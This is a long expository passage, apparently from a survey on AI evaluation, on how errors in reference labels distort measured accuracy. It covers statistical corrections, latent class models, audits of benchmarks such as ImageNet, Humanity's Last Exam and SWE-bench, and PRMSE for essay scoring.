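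A system trained on labels from the same source as the test labels can easily share their errors. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes a classifier called Laya whose training and test labels came from the same generator. An independent labeler disagreed with 37 of the test labels, about 3.5 percent. Laya's answer differed from the test label on 39.9 percent of those items and on 12.2 percent of the others, so its apparent errors are concentrated where the labels are in doubt. Some of them may be correct answers that the test marked wrong. But Laya agreed with about 60 percent of the disputed labels, far more than it would have if all 37 were wrong and its errors were independent of theirs. Either many of the disputed labels are right, or Laya has learned some of the generator's mistakes.

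Label errors matter most when the system is better than its labels. Cormack and Kołcz, in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, found that labels from email users or outside adjudicators contain more errors than the best spam filters make. In an invented example, a filter misclassifies 0.5 percent of messages and the labels are wrong on 2 percent, with independent errors. The filter and the labels then disagree on about 2.5 percent of messages, and the label is wrong in about four fifths of those cases.

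### How many noisy labels equal one clean label

Cheap, noisy test labels can still be good value for money. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculated how many noisy labels are worth as much, on average, as one perfect label, assuming a known mislabeling rate and a labeler whose errors are independent of the system's. They found that this number can be surprisingly low for realistic error rates.

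The exchange rate follows from the sampling variances. With n perfect labels, the estimate of A has a variance of A(1 − A)/n. With n noisy labels, the corrected estimate has the variance of the observed accuracy divided by (1 − 2e)². The ratio of the two simplifies to

noisy labels per clean label = 1 + e(1 − e) / ((1 − 2e)² A(1 − A)).

| True accuracy | 5% of labels wrong | 20% of labels wrong |
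|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 10.4 |
| 99% | 6.9 | 45.9 |

If an expert charges ten times as much per label as a crowd worker who is wrong 5 percent of the time, the crowd worker is the better value in all three rows. The crowd worker's advantage shrinks as systems improve, because the system makes fewer errors relative to the errors in the labels.

The table also assumes that e is known exactly. For the observed score of 92 percent, a label error rate of 3 percent implies a true accuracy of 94.7 percent, and a rate of 7 percent implies 98.8 percent. Collecting more noisy labels does not narrow that gap. Lam and Stork also derived upper and lower bounds on the true error rate when the labeler and the system are not independent.

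### Correcting a rate when the two kinds of mistake differ

A single error rate is often too crude, because graders may miss true cases more often than they raise false alarms, or the reverse. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave the standard correction for estimating how common a disease is. The people who test positive are the sick whom the test detects and the healthy whom it wrongly flags. If p is the true share of sick people,

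observed share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The same formula corrects an AI system's accuracy when a grader judges each answer right or wrong, with a correct answer taking the place of the disease. Setting both sensitivity and specificity to 1 − e gives the accuracy formula above.

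Goldberg, in *A Surprising Pitfall of Human Judgement and How to Correct It*, simulated this situation for a system that is right 70 percent of the time. The simulated judges recognized 90 percent of its correct answers and 95 percent of its incorrect ones. On samples of 1,000 items, they put its accuracy at about 64 percent on average, with the usual error bars of 3 points either way excluding the true value. Goldberg then applied the correction, using judge error rates estimated from 200 correct and 200 incorrect items that experts had checked. The mean squared error of the accuracy estimate fell from 0.0037 to 0.0007, even though the corrected estimates varied more from sample to sample.

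The correction assumes that the judges' error rates apply to the system being evaluated. Suppose a second system is also right 70 percent of the time but writes more persuasive wrong answers, so that the judges recognize only 80 percent of them as wrong. The judges will mark 69 percent of its answers right. An evaluator who corrects this figure with the first system's error rates gets 75 percent and wrongly concludes that the second system is 5 points better. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues therefore allow a separate sensitivity and specificity for each group in a comparison.

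Their worked example shows how much the corrected prevalence depends on the test's sensitivity and specificity. In an East African study, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3 percent) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. An earlier validation study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1 percent and its specificity at 96.9 percent. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity, because the validation study included only 32 women without HIV. Testing thousands more women in the main study would therefore have barely reduced the standard error.

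The formula can also return impossible values. If 6 of the 225 women had tested positive, the observed share would have been below the test's false-positive rate of 3.1 percent, and the estimated prevalence would have been negative. When sensitivity and specificity add up to one, the denominator is zero. A positive result is then equally likely for the sick and the healthy, so the test provides no information about who is sick.

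### Rare findings and AI-written labels

False alarms in the reference labels do the most damage when the condition is rare. Hospitals evaluating a diagnostic model on many scans often take the reference labels from radiologists' written reports, and increasingly use a large language model (LLM) to extract them. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated how the LLM's mistakes affect the evaluation, using 10,000 artificial cases at a time.

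Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have the disease, the diagnostic model is perfect, and the LLM has a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. The LLM labels all 1,000 sick patients positive, along with 900 of the 9,000 healthy ones. The diagnostic model flags only the sick patients, so the evaluation counts the other 900 as misses. Its observed sensitivity is 1,000 / 1,900, or about 53 percent. (The abstract gives this figure for a specificity of 95 percent, which would produce 69 percent. The results section is correct.) The model's observed accuracy would still be 91 percent, so the error mainly affects sensitivity, the measure that matters most for a rare disease. At a prevalence of 90 percent, the error mainly affects specificity instead, and an LLM sensitivity of 90 percent lowers a perfect model's observed specificity to about 53 percent.

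Chavoshi and colleagues found that noisy labels consistently make models look worse than they are, but in their random trials they generated the model's errors independently of the errors of the LLM that supplied the labels. They also calculated how far the results could move if the errors overlapped as much or as little as possible. For a diagnostic model with 95 percent sensitivity and specificity, at 10 percent prevalence, the range was widest when the LLM had 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. The observed sensitivity could then be anywhere from 63 to 100 percent, compared with 65 percent if the errors were independent. A hospital that trained its diagnostic model on the same LLM's labels could get a result much closer to the top of that range.

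If the LLM's specificity is below 95 percent, it raises more false alarms than this model does, so the model's observed sensitivity falls below its true value even with the greatest possible overlap. In the simulation, raising the LLM's specificity from 90 to 100 percent reduced the uncertainty in observed sensitivity by up to 24 points, compared with 6 points for the same improvement in its sensitivity. Someone writing the LLM's instructions for a rare finding should therefore worry more about false alarms than about missed cases.

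### Estimating graders' accuracy without the truth

So far the evaluator has needed to know how often the labels are wrong. With enough graders, the evaluator can estimate that rate from the pattern of their agreement. Statisticians call the model used for this a latent class model because it treats the true answer as a hidden category.

Walter and Irwig count unknowns and observations, much like the count for scores in the previous section. Each grader adds two unknowns, a sensitivity and a specificity, and the prevalence adds one more. The observations are the shares of items with each combination of verdicts. One of these shares is redundant because they add up to 100 percent.

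| Graders | Unknowns | Observed shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Three graders are enough to recover each grader's error rates and the true share of positives, p, if their errors are independent given the true label. Two graders' verdicts are then correlated only because both depend on the truth. Let J be a grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The covariance between graders 1 and 2 is p(1 − p)J₁J₂, and the other pairs follow the same pattern. Multiplying the covariances for pairs 1–2 and 1–3 and dividing by the one for pair 2–3 gives p(1 − p)J₁², which no longer involves graders 2 and 3. The average product of all three graders' deviations from their means then determines p, and each grader's share of positive verdicts separates sensitivity from specificity. Pepe and Janes (2007) derived formulas of this kind in *Insights into latent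 class analysis of diagnostic test performance* to show how latent class analysis turns two-way and three-way associations into error rates.

Walter and Irwig apply the model to three experienced readers who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining around the lungs. All three saw thickening in 34 men, none saw it in 1,513, and they disagreed about the remaining 145. The model estimates that 5.4 percent of the men had the condition. It also estimates that the readers missed 24, 36 and 25 percent of the cases, with standard errors of 11 to 17 points. Treating the majority verdict as the truth would have given lower miss rates of 15, 25 and 16 percent.

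The equations always have a second solution, which swaps the two categories. In that solution, nearly 95 percent of the men have thickened linings, and the readers are usually wrong. The data fit both solutions, so the analyst has to assume that the graders are better than chance.

In 1979 Dawid and Skene showed how to fit such models to any number of graders and categories. Their procedure starts with a guess about each item's true category, such as the majority verdict. It estimates every grader's error rates from these guesses, then uses the error rates to recalculate the probability of each category for each item, giving more weight to better graders. It repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene's data came from five anesthetists who rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. That required estimating 60 error rates, and Walter and Irwig warn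 that so many estimates are likely to be very unstable except in very large samples.

Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, describes an early use of the procedure in machine learning. In the 1990s, Smyth and colleagues used it to test how well individual scientists and a trained classifier could spot volcanoes in radar images of Venus, where nobody can check the answers. They estimated the true labels and scored the scientists and the classifier against them. Su objects to treating estimated labels as correct because their errors carry over into the score, and instead estimates accuracy directly from the probabilities.

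Two graders can be enough to estimate error rates if they label two groups of items with different prevalences. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, assumed that each test's error rates are the same in both groups. That leaves six unknowns (four error rates and two prevalences) and six observed shares, three from each group. They applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. The estimated prevalences were 2.7 and 71.7 percent, and the tests missed an estimated 3.4 and 3.1 percent of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0 and 3.3 percent.

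That result is reassuring, but it covers only the missed cases. Hui and Walter also say that independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of their tests were skin tests on the arm. Someone evaluating an AI system could try the method with an easy and a hard set of questions, but graders probably make more mistakes on the hard ones, which would violate the assumption that error rates are the same in both sets.

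### Different explanations for the same labels

Walter and Irwig doubted that independence holds in practice. Borderline patients are hard for everyone to classify, and doctors with similar training tend to misclassify the same people. Walter and Irwig cite Vacek's 1985 analysis of the Hui–Walter method, which found that positively correlated errors generally make the estimated error rates too low. Shared errors look like accuracy, as the previous section showed for scores.

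When some graders make the same errors, the accuracy of another grader can also be underestimated. In the X-ray study, the second reader appears to miss the most cases, but Walter and Irwig note that the results are also consistent with correlated errors by the other two. The table below compares their estimates with an illustrative alternative, calculated from the same data, which assumes that readers 1 and 3 raise false alarms about some of the same healthy men.

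| | Independent errors | Readers 1 and 3 share false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Men with the condition | 5.4% | 3.9% |
| Cases missed by reader 1 | 24% | 24% |
| Cases missed by reader 2 | 36% | 10% |
| Cases missed by reader 3 | 25% | 26% |
| False alarms by reader 1 | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| False alarms by reader 2 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| False alarms by reader 3 | 1.0% | 2.2% |

Both columns reproduce all eight counts in the data, apart from rounding. Reader 2 is the worst at finding cases in one column and the best in the other. The two explanations also give different probabilities for individual men. Readers 1 and 3 saw thickening in 19 men whom reader 2 called healthy. Each of these men has a 99 percent chance of having the condition if errors are independent, but about a 20 percent chance under the alternative.

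More graders would help expose this problem, because with four or more there are observations left over to test the model. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests*, note that standard methods need at least four tests to estimate a model with dependent errors. But the analyst still has to choose a form for the dependence. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the wrong choice can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which choice is wrong. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of the method's use in diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, two common forms of dependence are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten or fewer tests,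 even though they give substantially different estimates.

Some kinds of shared error can't be detected from the labels, however many graders there are. Suppose that graders label claims true or false by how plausible they sound. Half the claims are true, and plausibility matches the truth for 80 percent of the true claims and 80 percent of the false ones. Each grader judges plausibility correctly 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. A latent class model will fit these labels perfectly, but its hidden category will be plausibility rather than truth, so it will estimate each grader's accuracy at 90 percent. The graders' true accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent.

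With many such graders, the inferred labels would match plausibility almost exactly. An AI system that answered purely by plausibility would score close to 100 percent even though its true accuracy was 80 percent, while a system with a true accuracy of 90 percent and errors unrelated to plausibility would score about 74 percent. Pepe and Janes conclude that analysts must justify their assumptions about dependence partly from a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests work. For AI graders, that would mean knowing what affects their verdicts besides correctness.

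The size of the problem in practice is disputed. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) reports simulations in which some other characteristic of the patients affects both of two tests. Ignoring the resulting dependence generally caused little bias, even when the characteristic had a moderate effect. This result may apply better to two medical tests with different mechanisms than to language models trained on much the same text. Su cites an experiment by Holodnak and colleagues on estimating a classifier's accuracy from noisy labels, which is the task AI evaluators face. The experiment found that methods that assume independence become less reliable as the labelers become more dependent.

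Albert and Dodd later studied what happens when the true status of some patients is known. According to a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, knowing it for even a small percentage of patients makes the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

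## How often reference labels are wrong

The corrections so far need a label error rate, and the most direct way to find one is to relabel the benchmark. People with more time, expertise or help than the original labelers label the items again, and an old label counts as an error if it conflicts with the new one. These audits have found error rates from 0.15 percent to about a third. They also show that label errors cluster on the items that AI systems fail, which causes more trouble for the corrections than a high average rate does.

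### The 2021 audit of ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. One set, QuickDraw, has 50 million drawings, too many to check every label, so they used trained classifiers to flag labels that looked doubtful. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where they reviewed a random sample of the flagged items. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels failed this check. The estimated error rates ranged from 0.15 percent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1 percent for QuickDraw, and averaged 3.3 percent.

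These figures are minimums because the crowd workers saw only flagged labels. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes, and the method put its error rate at 5.8 percent. Experts then reviewed nearly 2,000 of the photographs, spending 67 seconds on each, compared with the crowd workers' 5 seconds. They rejected 16 percent of the unflagged labels, which put ImageNet's error rate closer to 20 percent. More than half of those rejected labels named something that was in the photograph, but the photograph also showed an object from another class. The 20 percent figure therefore depends heavily on whether such labels count as wrong.

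Automatic flags probably miss the subtler mistakes. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a different detector on training labels. The detector caught 54 percent of the errors between unrelated classes but only 28 percent of those between similar ones.

### Newer audits of images, text, science and code

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled all 50,000 ImageNet photographs from scratch. Seven trained annotators drew a box around every prominent object and named its class. About 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8 percent of photographs that show no ImageNet class. A third of the photographs show several classes, and the study counted a label for these as correct if it named any one of them.

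Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed an even larger set, 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco litigation in 16 categories. They found 10.5 percent of the labels wrong, from 1.5 percent of résumés to 31.3 percent of letters. The original release did not define the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own criteria for which labels were wrong. The best published accuracy on this benchmark is 98.8 percent. If the test pages have the same error rate as the rest, a system with that score must repeat the wrong label on at least 9.3 percent of test pages, and its true accuracy is at most 90.7 percent. Larson and Leach also found that 35.2 percent of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, which may help explain how models learn the wrong labels.

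In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) compared the answers of 114 models on seven text benchmarks. They flagged 874 of about 19,000 questions because stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to match the answer key. Of the flagged questions, 81 percent were mislabeled or had no clear best answer, against 3 percent of the others, which implies an overall rate of 6 to 7 percent. Some mistakes in older benchmarks reappeared in newer ones that reused their questions. But GPT-5.4 made the final judgment on each question, based on the judgments of several strong models. If strong models make the same mistake, this procedure could flag a correct answer key and then wrongly confirm it as an error.

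Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, has had several audits. In July 2025, FutureHouse used its own AI agent and outside experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers, supported about 50 percent and left about 20 percent open to interpretation. Experts had spent only a few minutes on each question when the exam was put together, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's developers later reported an error rate of 18 percent from their own check.

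In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used domain experts and AI cross-checks to review all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Some revisions corrected only the explanation accompanying an answer, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers.

In coding benchmarks, the reference label is the result of automated tests, which can fail a correct program or pass a faulty one. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers check each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of these tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent) had serious flaws. One test required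 a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so working solutions that used another name failed. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark, and some of the other 362 may also be flawed. The best model at the time scored 80.9 percent and so failed about 95 tasks. Flawed tasks could account for most of those failures.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), and engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task description specified one space but the hidden test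 required two. Other tests checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. The best models passed 80.3 percent of the tasks, which exceeds the share that were sound, so the broken tasks they passed must make up at least about 8 percent of the benchmark by the agents' count, or 14 percent by the engineers'.

### Tests built from items that models fail

When models do well on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one by keeping only the items that current models get wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how this filtering affects label quality. A model's answer is marked wrong either because the item is hard or because the label is wrong, and the filter keeps both kinds of item. Adding more models to the filter steadily removes correctly labeled items, because eventually one of the models answers correctly. A mislabeled item is removed only if some model gives the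 same wrong answer as the label.

Guo ran screens of this kind on ImageNet's validation photographs, using 103 public classifiers and treating the labels from Volkov and colleagues as the truth. The label was wrong on 11.1 percent of the photographs. (Guo set aside the uncertain cases, which probably explains the small difference from 12 percent.) The share was 28 percent among photographs that ResNet-50, a standard classifier, got wrong, and 61 percent among the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong. Only 11 percent of those 1,892 were correctly labeled photographs of a single class, which are the failures a benchmark builder hopes for.

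The arithmetic is simple. If π is the share of wrong labels among all items, f the share of items that survive the screen, and c the share of mislabeled items that survive it, then

share of wrong labels among survivors = π × c / f.

The strictest screen kept about 3.7 percent of all photographs (f), including about 21 percent of the mislabeled ones (c) and 1.6 percent of the correctly labeled ones. The formula therefore gives 0.111 × 0.21 / 0.037, or about 63 percent, close to the 61 percent that Guo measured. The other 79 percent of the mislabeled photographs dropped out because at least one of the 66 classifiers, all of which had learned from ImageNet's training labels, gave the same wrong answer as the label.

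Guo found that a single curve describes most of the screens:

share of wrong labels among survivors ≈ 1.3 × π × f^(−0.47).

Each time the share of survivors halves, the error rate among them rises by a factor of about 1.4. Guo fitted separate versions of the curve for different ways of tightening a screen, using only the 66 classifiers. On screens built from two other families of models, the predictions missed by 2.4 percentage points on average. These were new models on the same photographs, though. The results were more mixed when Guo replayed the rules behind published benchmarks and tried new images:

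| Screen | Wrong labels predicted | Wrong labels measured |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule, on ImageNet | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule, on ImageNet | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| All 66 classifiers fail, on ImageNet-V2 | 46% | 67% |
| ImageNet-A's rule, on ImageNet | 60.4% | 24.1% |

The prediction for ImageNet-A's rule was far off because the classifier in that screen could choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes, which made the screen look strict without making it more selective for label errors. With all 1,000 classes available, the prediction came within 4 points.

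The curve was off in the other direction on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Only 0.8 percent of CIFAR-10's test labels are wrong, but about half of the few images that passed the strictest screens were mislabeled. The best classifiers almost never fail on a correctly labeled CIFAR-10 image, so mislabeled images make up much of what remains after screening. The same should happen on other benchmarks as systems improve.

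Guo also checked two published benchmarks. About half of ImageNet-Hard's 10,980 images come from ImageNet, so Guo could match them to the new labels. For 32 percent of the 5,464 matched images with a clear verdict, none of the answers the benchmark accepts was correct. ImageNet-Hard's builders had already removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7 percent of the remaining labels were wrong.

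Wrong labels were not measurably more common in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet as a whole. A volunteer checked 200 ImageNet-A images and found wrong labels on 10 percent of the 140 they could decide. After the screen, people had picked out clear photographs of single objects, which may have removed many of the errors. The evidence is thin, because the rate among all 200 could be anywhere from 7 to 37 percent, depending on the 60 undecided images.

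The audits of science and coding benchmarks fit the same pattern. Guo counts Humanity's Last Exam among the tests that kept only questions that models failed, and OpenAI's 59.4 percent comes from tasks that o3 often failed. Neither audit measured the error rate among items that models solved, so we can't tell how much of the reported error rate comes from the screening.

### Why one error rate is not enough

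When label error rates differ between items, an evaluator can still put the average rate into the accuracy formulas and get the right answer if the differences are unrelated to whether the system succeeds. But the two are closely related. ImageNet's labels are wrong 11 percent of the time on average, but 28 percent of the time among ResNet-50's failures, so an evaluator who applied the average to those failures would underestimate how many have wrong labels.

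The relation between label errors and model errors also differs between systems. Volkov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, and EVA-02, a classifier trained for ImageNet, on photographs that show a single class. When the original label was right, GPT-5.4 named the correct class 81 percent of the time and EVA-02 97 percent. When the label was wrong, the figures were 46 percent for GPT-5.4 and 36 percent for EVA-02. The models' ranking reverses between the two groups, so no single adjustment for label error would suit both models.

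Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2, a reward model (a model that scores other models' answers), agreed with the wrong keys 78 percent of the time, against 38 percent for its peers. Its training data, a large collection of public preference data, may have included some of the benchmark's items or their sources. Tuning the model to the benchmark could also have caused the high agreement.

### What corrected labels do to scores

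Correcting the labels in the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard did not change the models' scores much, even though a third of those labels were wrong. Guo rescored the models on the 4,767 images that contain an ImageNet class, accepting only classes that the annotators had found in the image. The best model's accuracy rose from 64.3 to 65.3 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance, and models in the top ten moved by up to two places.

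The net change was small because two large changes nearly cancelled out. The model gained credit for 26 percent of its original errors, or about 9 percent of the images, and lost it for 13 percent of its original successes, or about 8 percent. By Guo's counts, roughly 22 percent of these images had a wrong label. With 1,000 classes, a system whose errors were independent of the label errors would almost never repeat a wrong label. An evaluator who knew the 22 percent rate and assumed independence would therefore have corrected the score from 64.3 percent to more than 80 percent, which would have been far less accurate than leaving it alone.

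The results also depend on the scoring rule. If the original label still counts as correct alongside the new ones, the best model gains 8.0 points, because answers that match a wrong original label are still marked correct.

Other audits found larger changes in scores, but not in rankings:

| Study | Benchmark | Change in accuracy | Change in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo | ImageNet-Hard, ImageNet half | +1.0 point for the best model | up to two places in the top ten |
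| Volkov and colleagues | ImageNet, image classifiers | +0.1 to +1.2 points | up to two places among all ten models |
| Volkov and colleagues | ImageNet, general-purpose models | +5.1 to +6.1 points | none |
| Zhai and colleagues | Humanity's Last Exam | +7.8 to +11.5 points | none among seven models |

The gains on Humanity's Last Exam come from the questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues changed. Models had scored only 8 to 20 percent on the original versions, so few of their answers could have been wrongly marked correct, and they scored 43 to 52 percent on the revised versions. These questions seem to make up about a quarter of the exam, since the gain on the whole exam is about a quarter of the gain on them. Not all of the gain comes from correcting the answer key, because clearer wording can also make a question easier.

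With new ImageNet labels, the general-purpose models gained most and the specialized classifiers least, as expected if the classifiers had learned the original labelers' mistakes. In a related result, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) found in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that recent classifiers' gains were substantially smaller on an earlier set of new labels than on the original ones, so part of the classifiers' progress had been in matching the original labels.

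Northcutt and colleagues also found that correcting the labels barely changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but on the mislabeled images alone, the order nearly reversed. NASNet, the best model by the original labels, fell to 29th place, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models learn the labelers' systematic mistakes more thoroughly. The selection of images may also have contributed. They used images where ResNet-50 had proposed a different label and crowd workers had agreed with it, which favors models that resemble ResNet-50. ResNet-50 itself rose to second place.

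Annotation errors can distort rankings as well as scores. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites work by Jin and colleagues that found this in benchmarks that ask models to write database queries. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex also rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook a version of Anthropic's Claude Code when the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its index of coding agents. That change does not measure label error, because the firm replaced the whole test after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

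### Errors in the new labels

Relabelers make mistakes too. Guo compared the ImageNet labels from Volkov and colleagues with those from Beyer and colleagues, and the two agreed on whether the original label was right for 86 percent of the images. Most original labels are right, so high agreement is easy to reach. Of the 9,858 original labels that at least one team rejected, both rejected only 3,008, or 31 percent. The overall error rate is 11.1 percent by one set of labels and 15.7 percent by the other. Guo's main result holds under both sets, with error rates of 61 and 69 percent among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong.

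Many relabelers also get help from AI systems, whose mistakes can end up in the new labels. Beyer and colleagues' raters only accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. Volkov and colleagues showed their annotators model predictions and acknowledge that the predictions may have influenced them. This could explain some of the general-purpose models' gains on ImageNet. AI systems can't simply replace the people, either. In Guo's check of ImageNet-A, two AI judges working together caught only one of the 14 wrong labels that the volunteer had found.

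Some items have no single right answer, such as the one-third of ImageNet's photographs that show several classes, the one-fifth of the chemistry and biology answers that experts could read either way, and pairs of chatbot responses that are about equally good. The error rate for such items depends on how they are counted. Fuller's model assumes that every item has one true value, so before applying the model, an evaluator has to remove these items or decide which answers to accept.

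## What repeated measurements show

An evaluator who cannot get better labels for a benchmark can still repeat the ordinary measurement, by having a second person rate each essay or by running the same AI grader several times. Disagreement between measurements of the same item provides an estimate of the noise that changes from one measurement to the next. An error that recurs in every measurement produces no disagreement, so repeating the measurement does not reveal it.

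Which errors recur depends on what changes between measurements. If one rater scores every essay twice, that rater's preference for long sentences affects both scores. If a second rater with different preferences gives the second score, the first rater's preference makes the two scores differ. A preference that all raters share affects every score, no matter how many raters score the essay.

### Predicting an essay's true score

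Educational testing companies often have two people score the same essay, and a statistic called the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE, makes use of this. The statistician Shelby Haberman introduced it in 2008. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, recommend it for AI systems that score essays and speech. If M is the system's score and T the true score,

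PRMSE = 1 − (average of (M − T)²) / Var(T).

A perfect system gets 1, and a system that gives every essay the average true score gets 0. Nobody observes T, but with two ratings per essay the evaluator can estimate both parts of the fraction:

1. Half the average squared difference between the two ratings gives the rater error variance, V.
2. The variance of the essays' average ratings, minus V/2, gives Var(T).
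3. The average squared difference between the system's score and the average rating, minus V/2, gives the system's true mean squared error.

The last two steps subtract V/2 because averaging two ratings halves the variance of their independent errors. The third step also assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated to the system's.

The essay scorer from the earlier sections has a mean squared error of 0.15 in a single run, on essays whose true quality has a variance of 1. Its PRMSE is therefore 0.85. The more familiar R² uses the observed rating in place of the true score, so it would be 0.68 against one rater with an error variance of 0.25, and 0.76 against the average of two such raters.

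By the same formula, a second human rater would have a PRMSE of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the system predicts the true score better than one rater does. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) proposes this comparison for judging AI graders of schoolwork. Evaluators need a comparison like this because, as Casabianca et al. note in a report for the Educational Testing Service, there is no widely accepted threshold for a good enough PRMSE.

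Loukina and colleagues tested PRMSE on simulated data, where they knew the true scores. They generated 10,000 responses, 25 scoring systems of varying accuracy, and 200 human raters in four groups. The average correlation between raters in a group ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. One system had an R² of 0.80 against the true scores. Against pairs of raters from the different groups, its R² varied from 0.43 to 0.71, while its PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82.

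Many researchers try to allow for poor ratings by comparing the correlation between two humans with that between a human and the system. In the simulation, the difference between these correlations ranged from −0.05 to −0.30 for the same system. When Loukina and colleagues assigned different raters to different systems, this method ranked some nearly perfect systems below mediocre ones, while PRMSE ranked the systems correctly. PRMSE does not change the order of systems evaluated against the same ratings, so it is mainly useful for comparisons between datasets.

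Estimating rater error requires many double-scored responses. With 100 double-scored responses and the worst raters, the PRMSE estimates for one system spanned a range of 1.01, and some were around 1.6, although the true value cannot exceed 1. With 1,000 responses, the range was 0.24 for the worst raters and 0.06 for the best. The precision of the estimates depended on the number of double-scored responses, not their share of the dataset. Loukina and colleagues recommend double-scoring at least 1,000 randomly chosen responses, although 500 may be enough if the raters' correlation exceeds 0.65.

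A study with a fixed budget has to balance the number of ratings per item against the number of items. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* reports that about 1,000 total ratings can give highly reproducible results if that balance suits the metric. Capturing the full range of opinion about an item takes more raters per item, but for other purposes adding items helps more.

Loukina and colleagues drew each simulated rater's errors independently, so their data satisfied PRMSE's main assumption by design. A real scoring program can assign essays to many raters at random, which keeps one person's habits from affecting every essay. Random assignment cannot remove habits that all the raters share, and these become part of the true score, because PRMSE defines the true score as the average over infinitely many raters.

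The effect can be large. Suppose that, in the essay example, 0.15 of the raters' error variance of 0.25 is common to all raters, and that two systems each have a true mean squared error of 0.15. The correct PRMSE for both is 0.85, but the estimate is 0.74 if a system's errors are unrelated to the raters' and 1.00 if its only error is the one the raters share.

### Which human errors recur

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) attributes an annotator's error to three sources: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and temporary circumstances such as fatigue. The table shows which of these a second label can reveal.

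| Source of error | Same person labels again | Someone else labels |
|---|---|---|
| An ambiguous item that misleads everyone | recurs | recurs |
| An annotator's lack of medical training | recurs | can change |
| Fatigue or distraction | can change | can change |

Chew and colleagues also allow the true label to differ between people. Two annotators may have different but stable views of what counts as offensive, in which case their disagreement is not an error.

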